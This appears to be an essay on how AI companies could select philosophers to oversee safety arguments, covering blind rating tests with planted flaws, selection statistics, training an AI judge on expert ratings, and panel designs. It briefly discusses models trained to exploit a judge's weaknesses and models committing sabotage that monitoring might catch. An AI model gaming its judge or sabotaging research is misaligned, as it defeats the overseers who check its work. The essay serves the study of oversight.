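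In late 2025, Wei Dai complained that alignment teams at AI companies had virtually no professional philosophical oversight, and could name only Askell as an exception. Dai compared this to building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The labs now employ more philosophers, but Dai may still be right about oversight. Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the "constitution" that describes it. Lederman's job covers "alignment and character". Designing a model's values is important philosophical work, but the published descriptions don't show that any of these philosophers has the authority to reject a safety argument.

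The Week reports Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed rules for ChatGPT. Those philosophers could have contributed to the rules without any of them checking the research behind a later decision to release a model. The article also mentions critics who accuse the industry of "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers for appearances. A company could answer them by publishing which decisions its philosophers can block.

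Dai's comparison with physicists also overstates philosophers' expertise because, as Dai acknowledges, ethics has no settled theory for them to apply. Dai even suggests that companies may have avoided philosophers because of the record of bioethics. That field has professional oversight, yet trials that deliberately infect volunteers were off limits during the Covid pandemic. Hiring more philosophers would address the complaint about numbers, but to get better oversight, a company would also have to find out which of them judge arguments well.

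### An illustrative test

Suppose a company has 200 applicants for 20 jobs as overseers. It could run the following process, which is only an illustration and which nobody seems to have tried as a whole:

1. Applicants work alone and rate 40 short arguments without knowing who wrote them.
2. A month later, they rate some of these arguments again, in a new order and with new wording.
3. They look for flaws in a further set of arguments, half of which the company has deliberately damaged.
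4. They explain each verdict in at most 150 words.
5. The best 40 applicants form panels of five. The members of each panel rate new arguments separately, then discuss them and may revise their ratings.

Hiding the author stops applicants from deferring to a famous name. The ratings should identify anyone who can't tell a refutation from a blunder. The company can also include pairs of equally good arguments for opposite conclusions, as in MoReBench, to catch applicants who rate an argument higher just because they agree with its conclusion. The ratings are less useful for comparing strong applicants. When Cooper and colleagues discussed their own ratings, they found that strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 were hard to pin down, and that there was sometimes no concrete reason why two raters differed by less than 0.3. The company also needs reference ratings to compare applicants with,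 and sharing a bias with the people who supplied them will raise an applicant's score.

The repeated cases identify applicants whose verdicts depend on order or wording. Each applicant has to see both versions of a case so that the company can tell whose verdicts changed. As with other consistency tests, an applicant who makes the same mistake twice will pass, and one who corrects a mistake will look inconsistent unless the company reads the explanation.

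Because the company knows which flaws it planted, it has an answer key, which conceptual questions normally lack. For example, it could take an argument that a model is honest and change the meaning of "deceive" partway through. The premise that the model never deceives users would mean that it never states a falsehood, but the conclusion would use the same words to mean that it never leaves them with a false belief. The test also needs the undamaged arguments, because otherwise an applicant could get full marks by calling every argument flawed.

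This step misses any type of flaw that nobody at the company has thought of. Asking several AI models to plant some of the flaws would widen the range, though probably not to flaws that both the models and the staff overlook.

The written explanations show whether an applicant found the planted flaw or rejected the argument for a bad reason. They also keep an applicant from being marked wrong for finding a real flaw in an argument the company believed was sound. The explanations have a word limit because readers tend to overrate long ones. But applicants can reach a verdict by instinct and then invent a good reason for it, or have an AI system write one. Supervising the test would prevent them from using AI. Since overseers will have AI help on the job, the company could then run another round with an AI assistant that sometimes gives bad advice, and see who notices.

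Only the panels can test how applicants respond when a colleague disagrees. Cooper and colleagues keep every original rating, and a rater who revises one can record the reason. A company that did the same could see whether applicants changed their ratings because of a good objection or just because a colleague was confident. It could also see whether an applicant who was the only one to find a planted flaw convinced the rest of the panel. A mistake that the whole panel shares would still go unnoticed. Discussion is also slow, at eight to nine minutes per critique in Cooper and colleagues' meetings, so it makes sense to reserve this step for finalists.

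### What the scores would be worth

If test scores and quality of judgment together follow a normal distribution, the top 10 per cent of applicants average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Only part of that advantage carries over to their judgment:

average gain in judgment = 1.75 × r standard deviations

where r is the test's validity. With a validity of 0.3, the gain is 0.53 standard deviations, and an average hire would judge better than about 70 per cent of the applicants. With a validity of 0.05, the gain is 0.09, and an average hire would be better than about 53 per cent, which is hardly an improvement on choosing by lot.

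Suppose that the average applicant catches half of the subtle errors in AI-written research, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. People hired with the better test would catch about 55 per cent, and those hired with the worse one about 51 per cent. Suppose also that their approval is used first to train the AI system and then to review its work, and that training removes the same share of errors as they catch. If they catch a share c, the share that survives both stages is (1 − c)². This is 25 per cent for average applicants, 20 per cent with the better test and 24 per cent with the worse one. Hiring with the better test, which has a validity of only 0.3, would therefore remove about a fifth of the errors that would get past average applicants.

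Nobody knows which of these figures is more realistic for a test of philosophical judgment. The forecasting research contains examples of both: average ratings of people's explanations correlated with accuracy at 0.40 for forecasters but only 0.07 for single forecasts. A company could get a rough idea by checking whether applicants who find planted flaws also find mistakes in old papers that were discovered only later. It would still have to assume that the result applies to undiscovered mistakes.

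Short tests are also very imprecise. If an applicant finds x of n planted flaws and p = x/n, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

An applicant who finds 14 out of 20 flaws could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent. At the low end, the applicant would miss more than half of such flaws at work, and at the high end about one in seven. If the applicant finds 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60 and 78 per cent.

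Testing many people makes luck a bigger problem. If all 200 applicants had the same true rate of 70 per cent, about 21 of them would still find at least 17 of the 20 flaws. The company would hire its top tenth and wrongly conclude that they were exceptional judges. A second test with new flaws would reveal the mistake, because the same people would find about 14 on average.

Money is not a good reason to rely on a 30-minute application, because a longer test is affordable. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so a test with 100 damaged arguments and 100 sound ones would take an applicant roughly 17 to 50 hours. Paying applicants $75 an hour, the top of xAI's range, would cost at most $3,750 per person, or $150,000 for the best 40 applicants. That is small compared with the cost of training a leading AI model.

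### Training an AI judge on the chosen people

Twenty good overseers still couldn't read everything that thousands of AI agents write. A company could instead use their ratings to train an AI judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an early attempt, which used expert ratings from the argument dataset LMCA to fine-tune Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small language model. The model rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. Training made it more likely to choose digits close to the expert's rating. The researchers did this five times, each time splitting the critiques differently into training and test sets.

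In all five tests, the trained model ranked unfamiliar critiques better than the original model did. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. The improvement was greatest on weak critiques. In one test, the expert had rated 58 AI-written critiques at 0.1 or lower. The original model scored 29 per cent of these at 0.9 or higher, while the trained model scored none of them that high. For weak critiques written by humans, the share fell from 10 per cent to zero.

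A model that had only become harsher would also stop giving top scores, but it wouldn't rank the critiques more accurately. The fall from 29 per cent is therefore probably a real improvement, though with only 58 critiques, the true rate after training could be as high as about 5 per cent. The starting figure may also be unusually high, because LMCA used AI judges to help choose which AI-written critiques to include and deliberately kept some that those judges overrated.

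The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had learned more than particular phrases. In Mandarin translation, the trained model did worse than the original in two of the five tests. Training may have stopped too early, since longer training on one of the divisions cut the ranking error in Mandarin from 0.098 to 0.055. None of this proves that the model follows the arguments, because it could be using superficial clues that survive rewording and translation.

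An AI judge trained this way depends on which raters the company chooses. The researchers use the experts' ratings both to train the model and to test it. If an expert is wrong to dismiss appeals to intuition, a model that copies this mistake will get a better score, and the researchers can't detect the mistake from the experiment. The mistake can then spread to other projects that rely on the same ratings, such as *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*.

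The researchers' next step would be to train models to write arguments that the judge rates highly, and they expect those models to find and exploit its weaknesses. This training makes an overseer's blind spot much more harmful. A human overseer who can't spot a certain fallacy lets it through whenever it happens to occur, but a model trained against a copy of that overseer is rewarded for committing the fallacy, so it will occur more often. One safeguard would be to train separate judges on ratings from opposing philosophical schools and have people review the arguments the judges disagree about. This would require many more ratings than LMCA has, and from more people, since one person rated almost all of its critiques.

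### Who selects the selectors?

Somebody has to supply the reference ratings, plant the flaws and read the explanations. If these tasks also require good philosophical judgment, the company must first select the people who do them, which raises the same problem. MoReBench's second reviewers were experts who had already shown that they could write high-quality criteria, but someone first had to decide which criteria were high-quality.

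Some steps in selecting overseers require less skill than overseeing, so a company can carry them out without already employing excellent judges. Anyone can count how often an applicant reversed a verdict. Planting a flaw in an argument to test applicants is easier than finding one, because the person who plants it has to understand the argument but doesn't have to notice the flaw unaided. These steps can exclude weak applicants, but ranking the strongest is harder because no routine check will show which of them is right about a disputed premise.

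The company could at least find out how much its choice depends on who does the selecting. It could give the applicants' anonymous work to two groups with opposing philosophical views and ask each to choose 20 of the 200 applicants without consulting the other. If both groups chose at random, they would have about two names in common. If they had twelve in common, they would be responding to the same qualities in the work, ones that don't depend on the views that divide them. But the shared quality might be fluent writing, so the company would also have to check whether those twelve applicants did well at finding the planted flaws.

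### Depending less on selection

A company can also arrange its reviews so that they depend less on finding exceptional people. Suppose that each of three overseers has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, independently of the others. If the majority decides, the panel catches the flaw half the time, no better than one person. If an argument can't pass until someone has convincingly answered every objection, only one overseer needs to notice the flaw, and the chance that at least one does is 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5³). This rule also produces more false alarms. If each overseer wrongly objects to 10 per cent of sound arguments, 27 per cent of sound arguments will attract at least one mistaken objection. The extra false alarms are probably worth accepting when the argument is about whether a model is dangerous, provided the company doesn't dismiss the objections without answering them.

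The benefit disappears if all three overseers miss the same flaws, so they should have different backgrounds and philosophical views. Finding people who disagree about Newcomb's problem is much easier than determining who is right. But the overseers also need to be competent, because a poor judge with unusual views mainly adds bad objections.

Rules about process can help without requiring much judgment. A company could require anyone making a safety argument to list its assumptions, identify the ones that experiments support and name the result that would prove the argument wrong. A careful employee with no philosophical training could check that these items are there. Results from MoReBench suggest that such a check would miss failures to weigh considerations against one another. According to Handoko and colleagues, AI models met more than 80 per cent of the benchmark's criteria about avoiding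 harmful advice, but fewer than half of those about this kind of weighing. Longer responses also have more chances to satisfy a checklist, so the benchmark has a second score that corrects for length. An AI system trained to follow such rules may learn to mention its assumptions without examining them.

The remaining option is to make fewer decisions depend on arguments that nobody can verify. Dai recommends designing alignment methods that don't rely on controversial philosophical ideas, or explaining why the outcome would be acceptable under each position people find plausible. If a plan for running many copies of an AI system is safe whether they follow causal or evidential decision theory, the overseers don't have to decide which theory is correct. Some plans will still depend on an unsolved philosophical problem, and Dai wants researchers to tell company leaders, officials and the public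 when they do. Dai also supports pausing AI development.

Without pausing, a company can still limit which actions it bases on a disputed premise. For example, overseers might accept the argument that a model that committed no sabotage in tests will commit none in real use. If the company then lets the model do research under close monitoring, it may still detect sabotage if the overseers were wrong. But if the company removes the monitoring because of the argument, safety depends entirely on the overseers' judgment.
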